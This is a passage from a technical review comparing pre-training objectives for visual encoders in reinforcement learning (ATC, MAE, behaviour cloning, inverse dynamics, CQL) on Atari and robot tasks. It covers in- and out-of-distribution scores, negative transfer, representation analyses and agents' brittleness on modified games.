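where the sum runs over the second copies of every example in the batch, including the right one. The dot product y · q measures similarity, so the loss is low when y resembles its own partner more than it resembles the hundreds of others. The encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes one screen from another and can ignore small shifts and changes of brightness.

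**Contrastive learning from video.** Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC) uses the same loss but pairs each screen with the one three steps later. In Space Invaders, information about each missile's position and direction helps match these screens. The loss doesn't use actions, so ATC resembles the state-only objective that Rakelly and colleagues proved can discard information an agent needs. Another video method, R3M, adds a decoy from six steps ahead in the same recording, so the encoder must also distinguish the near future from the slightly later one. Kim and colleagues used only this part of the original R3M method.

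A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides part of its input and learns to reconstruct it. In this version, the network hides 90% of the 36 grid positions and predicts the image's pixels from the rest. The usual loss is the squared difference between predicted and true pixels, L = ‖ô − o‖². SiamMAE extends the method to video. It hides 95% of a screen one to three steps after the current one and reconstructs that later screen with the help of the intact current screen.

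**Behaviour cloning.** The network predicts the recorded player's action a from the observation o, with the loss

L = −log p(a | o).

If the player moves left whenever a missile is about to land, the encoder has to represent the missile, but it doesn't have to represent anything that never affected the player's choices.

**Inverse dynamics.** Inverse dynamics modelling (IDM) predicts the same action but also sees the next observation, o′:

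L = −log p(a | o, o′).

An inverse-dynamics model can infer that the action was "left" if the cannon has moved left between the two screens, whether or not a missile was coming. Inverse dynamics therefore favours features that the action changes, whereas cloning favours features that explain why the player acted.

**Self-prediction.** Self-Predictive Representations (SPR) is a world model in feature space. It encodes the current screen, takes in the next four actions one at a time, and after each one predicts the features of the resulting screen. Its loss has the same contrastive form as ATC's, added up over the four steps:

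L = −Σₖ log [ exp(yₖ · qₖ) / Σⱼ exp(yₖ · qⱼ) ].

Here yₖ is the prediction for k steps ahead, qₖ is the encoding of what actually happened, and the sum in the denominator includes other screens and other times. Because the actions are given, SPR comes close to the forward-information objective, the only one of Rakelly and colleagues' three objectives that provably preserves the information needed for every reward.

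**Conservative Q-learning.** CQL estimates the value of each action from the recorded rewards. Its loss has two terms:

L = (r + γ max Q̄(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))² + 0.1 × [ log Σ exp Q(o, a′) − Q(o, a) ],

where the maximum and the sum both run over the possible actions a′, and Q̄ is a lagged copy of the network. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The bracketed term lowers the estimates for actions that the recordings do not contain, which the network could otherwise overrate without ever being corrected. The version with this squared loss is CQL-M. CQL-D predicts a whole distribution of returns for each action instead of a single value.

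The bracket equals −log [ exp Q(o, a) / Σ exp Q(o, a′) ], which is the behaviour-cloning loss with Q-values in place of the usual action scores, so CQL is partly imitation. The remaining reward-based method, the Decision Transformer (DT), is even closer to imitation because it predicts the recorded action from the last few steps and the total reward still to come. Comparing these methods with plain cloning therefore shows the effect of adding reward to imitation, and no method in the study uses reward alone.

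Kim and colleagues group these objectives into four types by the data they use: images (CURL, MAE), video (ATC, SiamMAE, R3M), demonstrations (BC, SPR, IDM, and SPR combined with IDM) and trajectories with rewards (DT, CQL-M, CQL-D). Most methods trained for up to 100 passes through the data, but SPR trained for 25 and DT for 12.

### The interquartile-mean score

Points in different games are not comparable, so Kim and colleagues rescale each game's score:

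normalised score = (agent − random play) / (reference agent − random play).

Random play therefore gets 0 and the reference agent gets 1. The two groups of more familiar games use a fully trained DQN as the reference. The far-OOD games use the Rainbow agent that supplied the expert frames, and this agent had trained for only 2 million steps. In Surround, it scores −7.8 where random play scores −10.0, so a normalised score of 1 can mean rather poor play. This is partly why far-OOD scores are higher than the others. Only comparisons within a column of the table below are valid.

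Kim and colleagues combine scores across games using the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from every game and training run, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* as a compromise between the mean, which a few outlying games can dominate, and the median, which can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games.

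| Encoder | Cloning: in-distribution | Cloning: near-OOD | Cloning: far-OOD | Online: in-distribution | Online: near-OOD | Online: far-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen random | −0.008 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| MAE (image) | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.264 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.041 |
| CURL (image) | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.355 | 0.080 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| ATC (video) | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.537 | 0.069 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
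| SiamMAE (video) | 0.221 | 0.144 | 0.496 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| R3M (video) | 0.220 | 0.161 | 0.483 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| BC (demonstration) | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.440 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.074 |
| SPR (demonstration) | 0.266 | 0.158 | 0.396 | 0.159 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| IDM (demonstration) | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.532 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| DT (trajectory) | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.419 | 0.114 | 0.095 | 0.139 |
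| CQL-M (trajectory) | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.176 | 0.073 |
| CQL-D (trajectory) | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.486 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.064 |

### Results of the cloning test

The trade-off is clearest in the cloning results. On familiar games, CQL-M scores 0.330, BC 0.214 and ATC 0.139. On near-OOD games, BC leads with 0.231, followed by CQL-M at 0.203 and ATC at 0.164. On far-OOD games, ATC leads with 0.537, followed by BC at 0.440 and CQL-M at 0.390. CQL-M's lead over ATC therefore shrinks from 0.191 on familiar games to 0.039 on near-OOD games, and ATC leads by 0.147 on far-OOD games. The change of normalisation makes the sizes of these gaps hard to compare, but it does not explain the reversal, because both encoders are scored on the same scale within each set of games.

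ATC beats the BC encoder on the far-OOD games even though the BC encoder should have an advantage on every game, since its pre-training and the adaptation both use the cloning loss.

The strong claim fails when the pre-trained encoders are compared with the frozen random encoder. All eleven tabulated encoders beat the random one in all six columns. In the far-OOD cloning test, the random encoder scores 0.052, while the worst task-specific encoder, CQL-M, scores 0.390. Training on the actions and rewards of 50 other games produced features far more useful than random ones for arithmetic and trail-dodging. The results support the interesting form of the weak claim, in which task-specific features lose their lead over some task-agnostic ones.

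Of the task-agnostic methods, though, only those pre-trained on video do well far out of distribution. Still images are the most task-agnostic data in the study, since they contain no actions, rewards or motion, yet both image encoders, CURL and MAE, perform worse than every demonstration and trajectory encoder in all three groups of the cloning test. These results are better explained by a good encoder needing to learn how things move. If far-OOD performance depended instead on keeping task information out of pre-training, CURL and MAE should have done well.

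Reconstruction accounts for part of the image encoders' poor performance. A pixel loss weights every pixel equally, so a ball two pixels wide barely affects it. Kim and colleagues sorted the familiar and near-OOD games by object size and found that the masked methods did relatively well with large objects and poorly with small ones. In Breakout, where the ball is tiny, ATC scores 7.0 points in the cloning test and SiamMAE 2.3. In Kung-Fu Master, which has large fighters, SiamMAE scores about 9,500 and ATC about 4,000. The equal weighting is also why the two-bit game's reconstruction encoder kept colour. In *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise pre-training by image reconstruction and one-step prediction on the same grounds. They instead use separate contrastive losses for things that move at different speeds, so that a large static background cannot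 crowd out a small moving object.

The scores don't match the theory of sufficient objectives either. Among the methods that predict something about change, only forward prediction has a guarantee, yet SPR, which represents it here, has the lowest far-OOD cloning score of the five (0.396). ATC and IDM, which resemble the two objectives without a guarantee, score 0.537 and 0.532. However, the guarantee assumes perfect training and doesn't cover how easily a new head can use the features after 50,000 frames. SPR also had fewer passes through the data than ATC.

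### The online test is nearly a tie

With online learning, the far-OOD scores of the tabulated methods average 0.088 for images, 0.099 for video, 0.102 for demonstrations and 0.092 for trajectories. ATC, BC, SPR and CQL-M all score between 0.073 and 0.077. IDM scores highest, at 0.160, followed by DT, which trains on rewards.

Kim and colleagues argue that the two tests agree, and report correlations between the cloning and online scores of 0.85 in-distribution, 0.61 near-OOD and 0.63 far-OOD. But a moderate correlation over a dozen methods can coexist with a tie between groups, as it does here. On the near-OOD games, the online results even favour reward-based methods, with CQL-M scoring highest (0.176). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that reward-based methods lag behind demonstration- and video-based methods on unfamiliar games.

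The far-OOD tie is weak evidence in either direction, because the agents had hardly learned to play. After 50,000 steps, the best agent earned about 13 points in Klax, where the reference agent earns 2,125, and every agent in Surround finished within 0.3 points of random play. Differences between encoders cannot show until some head has learned enough to use their features. The cloning test avoids this problem by supplying expert actions, which makes it better evidence of what the features contain but weaker evidence of whether an agent could discover good play with them, as most reinforcement learning requires.

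### Whether SPR and inverse dynamics are task-specific

What these results imply about the trade-off depends heavily on how IDM is classified. Kim and colleagues class it as task-relevant because it uses actions. In the cloning test, it beats ATC on familiar and near-OOD games and is level with it on far-OOD games, scoring 0.532. It also has the best far-OOD score online. These results are a counterexample to the trade-off if IDM is task-specific, but one of the best arguments for task-agnostic training if it is task-agnostic.

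IDM and SPR are both task-agnostic under a definition that depends on reward and the choice of good actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, separates predictive, imitation and reward-based objectives, and SPR falls under prediction.

*Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) argues that inverse dynamics is well suited to data from many tasks when the network is not told which task each demonstrator was doing. A behavior cloning network has to infer the demonstrator's goal, because different goals call for different actions in the same state. An inverse dynamics network is also given the state that the action led to, so the goal matters much less. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Ha and Kim, 2025) combines forward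 and inverse prediction and keeps the older label, "task-relevant", for the resulting features, though it credits them with better performance on scenes the agent never saw in training.

Moving SPR and IDM into the group of video methods and averaging again is one way to test how much the result depends on the labels. The comparison is then between five objectives that model change without imitation or reward and four that use imitation, reward, or both.

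| Average score | In-distribution | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning test: ATC, SiamMAE, R3M, SPR, IDM | 0.222 | 0.169 | 0.489 |
| Cloning test: BC, DT, CQL-M, CQL-D | 0.286 | 0.209 | 0.434 |
| Online test: ATC, SiamMAE, R3M, SPR, IDM | 0.108 | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Online test: BC, DT, CQL-M, CQL-D | 0.161 | 0.139 | 0.087 |

The cloning result holds under the new grouping, with one group still leading on the near-OOD games and the other on the far-OOD games. The online result looks more like the trade-off than it did under the original labels. These groups were chosen after the results were known, and the far-OOD differences of 0.055 and 0.019 are smaller than the spread within each group. But the trade-off clearly doesn't come from how SPR and IDM were classified.

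### Five games and three training runs

The far-OOD score rests on five games and three runs, or 15 numbers per encoder, and the interquartile mean drops the outer ones. In the cloning test, the games that fall out are nearly always Klax and Othello. No encoder comes within 90% of the reference score in Klax. In Othello every encoder beats the reference, including the frozen random one, so the game does not separate them. The score is therefore roughly an average over Basic Math, Human Cannonball and Surround. Normalising the published cloning results game by game gives:

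| Encoder | Basic Math | Human Cannonball | Surround |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen random | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| ATC | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| SiamMAE | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| BC | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| IDM | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| CQL-M | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| CQL-D | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

About three quarters of ATC's lead over BC comes from Human Cannonball. Without that game, ATC would average 0.61 and CQL-D 0.69, so a reward-trained encoder would be ahead of the video encoder that best illustrates the trade-off. ATC's score in Human Cannonball is also unstable, at 2.8 points after standard pre-training but between 1.4 and 1.7 in three of the five variants described below.

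The ordering of the groups is more stable. On Basic Math and Surround alone, the video methods average 0.68, the demonstration methods 0.65 and the trajectory methods 0.61, with almost the same gaps as in the full score. The evidence for video methods in general is therefore more consistent than the evidence for ATC in particular, although the gaps are small and this comparison covers only two games.

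Having only three runs per game adds to the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues report 95% intervals computed by resampling the scores, but Agarwal and colleagues checked such intervals against a much larger set of runs and found that they are too narrow with only three runs. Intervals computed from five games also can't be used to predict the result on a sixth, however many runs there are.

Kim and colleagues also offer visual evidence from a few screens, using Eigen-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image to which a network responds most strongly. In Space Invaders, the BC and CQL-D encoders responded to the player's cannon and the ATC encoder did not. The pattern was the same in Assault, a shooting game that none of them had been trained on. The paper gives Surround as an example of a game where this focus stops being useful, but the scores there do not support it. ATC, BC and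 CQL-D finish within 0.04 of one another, and IDM is well ahead of all three.

### Changing the data and the network

Kim and colleagues repeated the cloning test with one method per data type, varying the quality and amount of recorded play and the size of the network. The weak recordings cover two stages at the start of a DQN's training, the expert recordings cover two stages at around the tenth, and the standard recordings cover all ten. Each set contains 10 million steps.

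| Pre-training | CURL | ATC | BC | CQL-D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **In-distribution** | | | | |
| Standard | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.316 |
| Weak play | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.183 | 0.253 |
| Expert play | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| 1 million steps | 0.069 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.181 |
| 100 million steps | 0.110 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.394 |
| Smaller network | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.167 | 0.184 |
| **Far-OOD** | | | | |
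| Standard | 0.355 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.486 |
| Weak play | 0.340 | 0.480 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| Expert play | 0.351 | 0.492 | 0.330 | 0.383 |
| 1 million steps | 0.250 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| 100 million steps | 0.454 | 0.509 | 0.382 | 0.504 |
| Smaller network | 0.403 | 0.611 | 0.479 | 0.531 |

Moving from standard to expert recordings lowers BC's far-OOD score by 0.11 and CQL-D's by 0.10. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because experts repeat themselves. The comparison between weak and expert play is cleaner, since each covers two stages. Moving from weak to expert play raises BC's and CQL-D's scores on familiar games (by 0.05 and 0.09) and lowers them on far-OOD games (by 0.08 and 0.04), while CURL's and ATC's scores hardly change on either. This may be the study's best support for the trade-off, because the objective, network and amount of data stay the same,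 yet recordings of players who are better at the familiar games make encoders trained on actions or rewards less useful for very different games.

**Amount of data.** Increasing the data from 1 to 100 million steps gives mixed evidence for the trade-off. BC fits it, since its in-distribution score more than doubles while its far-OOD score falls from 0.427 to 0.382. CQL-D is more task-specific than BC, yet its far-OOD score rises from 0.384 to 0.504 while its in-distribution score also doubles. ATC's far-OOD score falls from 0.582 to 0.509, which shrinks its lead over CQL-D from 0.198 to 0.005. At 100 million steps, CQL-D is therefore far better than ATC on in-distribution games and about equal on far-OOD games, so there is no trade-off between the two. However, CQL-D's near-OOD score falls from 0.187 to 0.161 with the additional data.

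The data-size runs also differed in how long the networks trained. Kim and colleagues made 100 passes through the 1-million-step and standard 10-million-step sets, but only ten through the 100-million-step set. Networks in the 10- and 100-million runs therefore saw about the same number of examples, though the larger set had ten times as many different ones. Networks in the 1-million run saw a tenth as many examples, so CQL-D's rise of 0.102 from 1 to 10 million steps could come from longer training. The rise from 10 to 100 million, which reflects variety alone, is only 0.018. That is too small to show that more data solves the problem, but if reward training simply narrowed features, we would expect a fall.

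With all four objectives, the smaller network, a ResNet-18 with half as many features per layer, does worse than the ResNet-50 on familiar games but better on far-OOD games. CQL-D, for instance, drops from 0.316 to 0.184 in-distribution and rises from 0.486 to 0.531 far-OOD. If encoders lost far-OOD performance because they lacked capacity, a larger one should have helped. But even the frozen random encoder does better in the smaller size (0.113 against 0.052), which suggests that at least part of the difference does not come from pre-training. Kim and colleagues reasonably call the effect of size on far-OOD performance unclear, given how few games there are.

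### Frozen encoders and training from scratch

The main results do not include training from scratch. Kim and colleagues report that the frozen video encoders slightly outperformed a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but their tables give no from-scratch score for the far-OOD games. If a network trained from scratch also scored just below the video encoders on those games, some task-specific encoders could score below it, which would be negative transfer by this stricter standard.

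The tables include from-scratch scores for the smaller network in the cloning test. Trained from scratch, it reaches 0.251 on familiar games, against 0.184 for the best frozen encoder, CQL-D. On near-OOD games it scores 0.156, and ATC, BC and CQL-D are all within 0.01 of it. The frozen CQL-D encoder therefore has a transfer gain of −0.068 on the games it was pre-trained on, so a change of task cannot explain the loss. As in Arnold and Sha's jumping game, freezing alone can make useful pre-training worse than no pre-training.

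*Sample-Efficient Atari RL with Self-Supervised Pretrained Visual Encoders* (Athiri, 2026), a Stanford course report on a small experiment, gives some idea of how much freezing an encoder limits performance. Athiri pre-trained a small network on recordings of Breakout with ATC or MAE, then trained a DQN on the same game for a million steps. With frozen encoders, the agents finished at 7.3 points (ATC) and 5.9 (MAE). With encoders that could adapt, they reached 29.2 and 31.2, reversing the order of the two methods. An agent trained from scratch finished at 46.6, although it took 400,000 steps to reach 20 points and the adapted ATC agent took 275,000. The experiment used one game and two runs per condition, so the exact figures mean little, but a fourfold difference between frozen and adapted encoders is hard to dismiss. Kim and colleagues expected their video encoders to do better if allowed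 to adapt. The same would presumably hold for the task-specific encoders, and nobody has shown which would gain more on the far-OOD games.

Pre-training on one Atari game can make an agent worse at another than training from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN agents on one game and then on another. An agent pre-trained on Space Invaders ended with 5.9 points in Pong, compared with 11.8 for an agent trained from scratch. Pre-training on Breakout instead raised the Pong score by 0.9 points. Both pre-training objectives were task-specific, so the harm depended on the pair of games as well as on the kind of objective.

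### A later comparison on robot tasks

The closest successor to the Atari study uses simulated robot arms and covers only in-distribution performance. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) pre-trained an encoder on successful demonstrations of a task, then trained the whole agent, including the encoder, on the same task with reinforcement learning. The agents differed only in the encoder's starting point.

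With PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, the average success rates on three tasks follow the same order as the Atari in-distribution scores:

| Starting point of the encoder | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Random weights | 86.4% |
| Time-contrastive learning from video | 89.6% |
| Imitation | 94.0% |
| Value learning | 95.7% |
| Value learning with an extra action-ranking loss | 96.8% |

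Most of the spread comes from a single task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, where the random starts varied widely. The advantage of task-specific pre-training largely disappears with a second learning algorithm, EXPO. Imitation and time-contrastive learning gave results similar to or worse than random weights. Value learning alone helped on one set of 15 tasks (83.7% against 79.1%) but not on the other three (89.7% against 90.6%). Only the version with the extra loss helped on both, reaching 90.5% and 97.8%.

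Hung and colleagues traced the weakness of plain value learning to a shortcut. In a recorded successful demonstration, the position of the robot's arm shows how far the task has progressed, so a network can predict the value without looking at the image. When they swapped the arm readings between recorded states, one standard method's value estimates followed the swap almost completely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete). Swapping the images instead hardly changed the estimates (0.09). The encoder got almost no training signal, even though the objective was as task-specific as possible.

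The remedy extends the bracketed term in CQL's loss. Plain CQL raises the value of the one recorded action relative to all others. The new loss also raises the value of actions proposed by a policy that imitates the demonstrations, so the network has to rank a range of good actions above bad ones, which requires information from the scene. In the nut-fitting task, a linear readout of the resulting features predicted the object's angle relative to the gripper with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.60 for time-contrastive features, 0.50 for imitation and 0.45 for a random encoder. The objective most closely tied to the task's reward therefore produced the features that best predicted this physical property of the scene.

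## What trained networks encode, and how they fail when a game is altered

Test scores measure how well a new head can use an encoder's features, but not which states the encoder represents similarly. Halvagal and colleagues looked for groups of similarly represented states in the activity of networks trained with two standard reinforcement-learning methods. They found that two agents can solve the same maze and still group its positions very differently.

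### States that match when actions are relabelled

The analysis needs a definition of when two states have the same structure. An MDP homomorphism is suitable because it can match an action in one state with a different action in another. Bisimulation is too strict because it compares actions by name. For example, suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right in a two-by-two grid, and the goal is the top right corner. The agent reaches the goal by moving up from the bottom right corner or right from the top left corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal, while swapping up with right and down with left, maps each of these two corners to the other.

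Formally, a symmetry g acts on both states and actions, and for every s, a and s′ it leaves transitions and rewards unchanged:

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a) and r(gs, ga) = r(s, a).

States that g maps to each other can share one abstract state. A table of Q-values for the full grid has 16 entries, one for each action in each square. Each entry equals its mirror image, so the agent only has to learn eight. The agent must still know which corner it is in to act, because the correct action is up in one and right in the other. An encoder can therefore make the two corners' features similar, but not identical.

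The condition on rewards ties the symmetry to one task. If the goal moves to the bottom right corner, that corner no longer matches the top left one, which is now as far from the goal as the grid allows.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests which grouping a network has learned:

1. Show the network every state and record the activity of one layer, which gives a vector z for each state.
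2. Subtract the average vector, so that only the differences between states remain.
3. For each pair of states, compute the cosine similarity, zᵢ · zⱼ / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Average the similarities over the pairs that a proposed grouping puts together. Compare the result with the average over all pairs, and with the same network before training.

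### Two agents in one maze

Halvagal and colleagues simulated a labyrinth that neuroscientists had used with mice, where reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. They trained one network with DQN, which learns Q-values, and another with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and also learns a value estimate. Both networks received an overhead view of the maze, had the same architecture up to the output layer, and learned to solve the maze.

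DQN's features were similar for positions that match under the homomorphism and much less similar for positions that only share a best action. PPO's features showed the reverse pattern. The two groups of pairs overlap too little to account for this difference. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% match under the homomorphism and 30% share a best action. Among the matching pairs, 62% also share a best action, so DQN's features were bound to show some similarity between positions with the same best action. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action also match under the homomorphism, so PPO's grouping cannot be a by-product of structure.

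DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns only from fresh play. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, which learns Q-values as DQN does but from its current play, as PPO does. In a smaller maze, with DQN and PPO retrained for comparison, Deep SARSA grouped positions as DQN did, so the objective seems to matter more than the source of the data. In Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, only DQN's features were more alike for mirror-image states than for random pairs, though the difference in Pong was slight.

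However, DQN may have grouped positions by value without representing the maze's layout itself. Positions that match in this maze are equally far from the goal and so have equal value, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that a good encoding of value would produce the same grouping.

Either way, the result fits the hierarchy of state abstractions, in which fewer states can be merged when the value of every action must be preserved than when only the best action must be. Task-specific objectives discard different information, and learning values can keep more of the environment's structure than learning a policy.

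### Transfer among three Atari games

The difference may matter for later learning. Halvagal and colleagues tested transfer from one Atari game to another with DQN, PPO and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns. Each agent trained on the first game for 10 million steps and got a new head for the second. The table shows the change in final score relative to an agent trained only on the second game.

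| First game | Second game | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space Invaders | Breakout | +1.30 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| Pong | Breakout | +0.75 | +0.54 | −0.41 |
| Breakout | Pong | +0.91 | +0.16 | −3.98 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | −5.89 | −1.39 | −4.17 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | +0.01 | +0.84 | −0.55 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | +0.89 | −1.50 | +1.10 |

DQN gained in five of the six cases and PPO in one. DQN's score rose by 1.30 in Breakout, nearly a third of the 4.15 points it scored without pre-training, but fell by 5.89 in Pong, the largest change in the table.

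Something about Space Invaders other than its symmetry must have caused that loss, although the proposed explanation is a change of symmetry. Space Invaders and Breakout both look much the same when mirrored left to right, while Pong looks much the same when mirrored top to bottom. If the change of symmetry were the cause, training on Breakout should also have hurt DQN's performance in Pong, but it improved it.

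The evidence is thin in other ways too. It comes from three games and three training runs per condition, and several of the gains are no larger than the spread between runs. It shows only a correlation between how an algorithm groups states and how well it transfers. To test causation, researchers could add a loss that pushes PPO towards structural grouping and check whether its transfer improves. The gains also depended on stopping training on the first game early. After 200 million steps on that game, transfer was neutral or negative, which the researchers attribute to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training.

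### Moving only the goal

Switching from Space Invaders to Pong changes the images, the physics and the reward together. Moving the goal in a maze changes only the reward, an option that none of the benchmarks in Kirk and colleagues' survey offered. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a maze of 15 by 15 squares. The input image showed the agent's position but not the goal, so moving the goal did not alter the image. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new value network for each of 173 goal positions, including the original.

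Some agents had an auxiliary task alongside the main one, such as reconstructing the input, predicting the next features or estimating values for other goals. For the last step of the encoder, some agents used ReLU, the standard function that sets negative numbers to zero. Others used the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which sorts each number into one of 20 bins and outputs a feature for each bin, most of them zero. The design produced 150 encoders and 25,950 combinations of encoder and goal.

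With ReLU, many encoders beat training from scratch when the new goal was close to the old one, meaning that the agent could easily get from one to the other. For distant goals, they did much worse than training from scratch, and nearly as badly as a value network fed raw pixels. This directly supports the strong claim, because frozen features shaped by one reward did harm when only the reward changed.

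Nearly all the encoders with FTA beat training from scratch, even without an auxiliary task, and the margin was about the same for near and distant goals. FTA adds no learned weights to the encoder. It outputs 640 features instead of 32, but a ReLU encoder with 640 features failed on distant goals just as the smaller one did. Whether the same task-specific objective led to negative transfer therefore depended on the activation function.

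Adding a more general objective helped less reliably. No auxiliary task made ReLU features useful for distant goals, and reconstructing the input generally did not help. The auxiliary task that worked best for ReLU on average was estimating values for five goals spread around the maze, which is a more varied form of reward prediction. The same task made FTA features worse. Because every encoder also learned from the original reward, the experiment does not show how an encoder trained without reward would have performed.

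Wang and colleagues also measured six properties of the features, to see which went with good transfer. The one closest to the question of specialisation is diversity. For two states, let d_v be the difference in value and d_z the distance between their features, each divided by its maximum. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

diversity = 1 − average over pairs of min(d_v / d_z, 1).

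Two squares on opposite sides of the goal can have nearly equal values. An encoder with high diversity still gives them clearly different features, while one with low diversity tends to give them similar features. Among ReLU encoders, those with low diversity transferred worst, and even the least diverse FTA encoder was more diverse than any ReLU encoder. More diversity was not always better, however, since the best FTA encoders were among the least diverse FTA encoders.

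In the mouse labyrinth, DQN groups together positions of equal value. This is efficient while the goal stays in place, but once the goal moves, those positions may no longer have the same value.

### What the actor and the critic keep

PPO is an actor-critic method: the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates V, the value of the current state. The two usually share an encoder, as they did in the labyrinth. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave each its own. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, and estimated how much information each encoder kept. For PPO, the changes relative to a shared encoder were:

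| Information in the features about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations follow one another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features track how the game unfolds, but the actor's features barely do. This agrees with the labyrinth result that value learning keeps more structure. However, value learning can leave out information needed to choose actions, as Garcin and colleagues illustrate with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is faulty, while the reward still to come, which the critic estimates, depends on how many parts are left. Features that contain only what the critic needs do not show whether the current part is faulty, so no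 actor could use them to choose well. DQN avoids this problem because it estimates a value for each action, so its features have to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Keeping more information also has a cost. Garcin and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation gap, with the full range of levels as the test set:

gap ≤ √(2D² I(Z; L) / n),

where n is the number of training levels, D is twice the largest possible return in absolute value, and I(Z; L) is the information that the actor's features Z carry about which level L the agent is in. Values depend on what lies ahead in a particular level, so features that encode value tend to identify the level, and an actor can use them to memorise the right moves.

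The experiments mostly fit this account. An auxiliary loss that arranges the actor's features by differences in value increased the information about levels and generally lowered performance. Yet two of the algorithms improve by feeding value information into the actor's encoder. They use large batches from many episodes, which favour information that holds across levels. Garcin and colleagues therefore suggest that the actor benefits from information common to all levels, and that it matters less whether this information concerns values or dynamics.

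The study's test levels have new layouts but the same rules and aims as the training levels, so an encoder can do well on them while keeping little more than the information that identifies the right action. If the aim changed, the critic's extra knowledge of how states follow one another might become useful, but the study did not test that.

The table shows that the actor's encoder held 37% more information about value even though the critic no longer trained it. This happened because the critic's estimates still influenced the policy, which led the agent to states whose screens revealed more about value. The encoder extracted about the same fraction of the available information as before. Measurements taken during an agent's own play can therefore reflect which states it visits as well as what it encodes. The labyrinth analysis avoided this by showing both networks every position.

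### Familiar games with small changes

The HackAtari toolkit alters games to test how trained agents play them. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded it to 224 variations of 33 games. Most variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so a harder task is unlikely to explain a lower score. They took agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and tested them, without further training, on 32 variations of 17 games.

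They also recruited people online and kept the data from 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a changed version for 15. The table shows scores before and after some of the changes. IMPALA is an actor-critic method with a more elaborate network than the DQN agent's.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boxing: player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
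| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
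| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. The DQN agent never got across when the traffic was stopped, even though there was nothing left to avoid. In Breakout, DQN and PPO scored slightly higher when all the bricks were turned red, but their scores collapsed when the ball and paddle were turned red. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played. People improved on 13 of the 15. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

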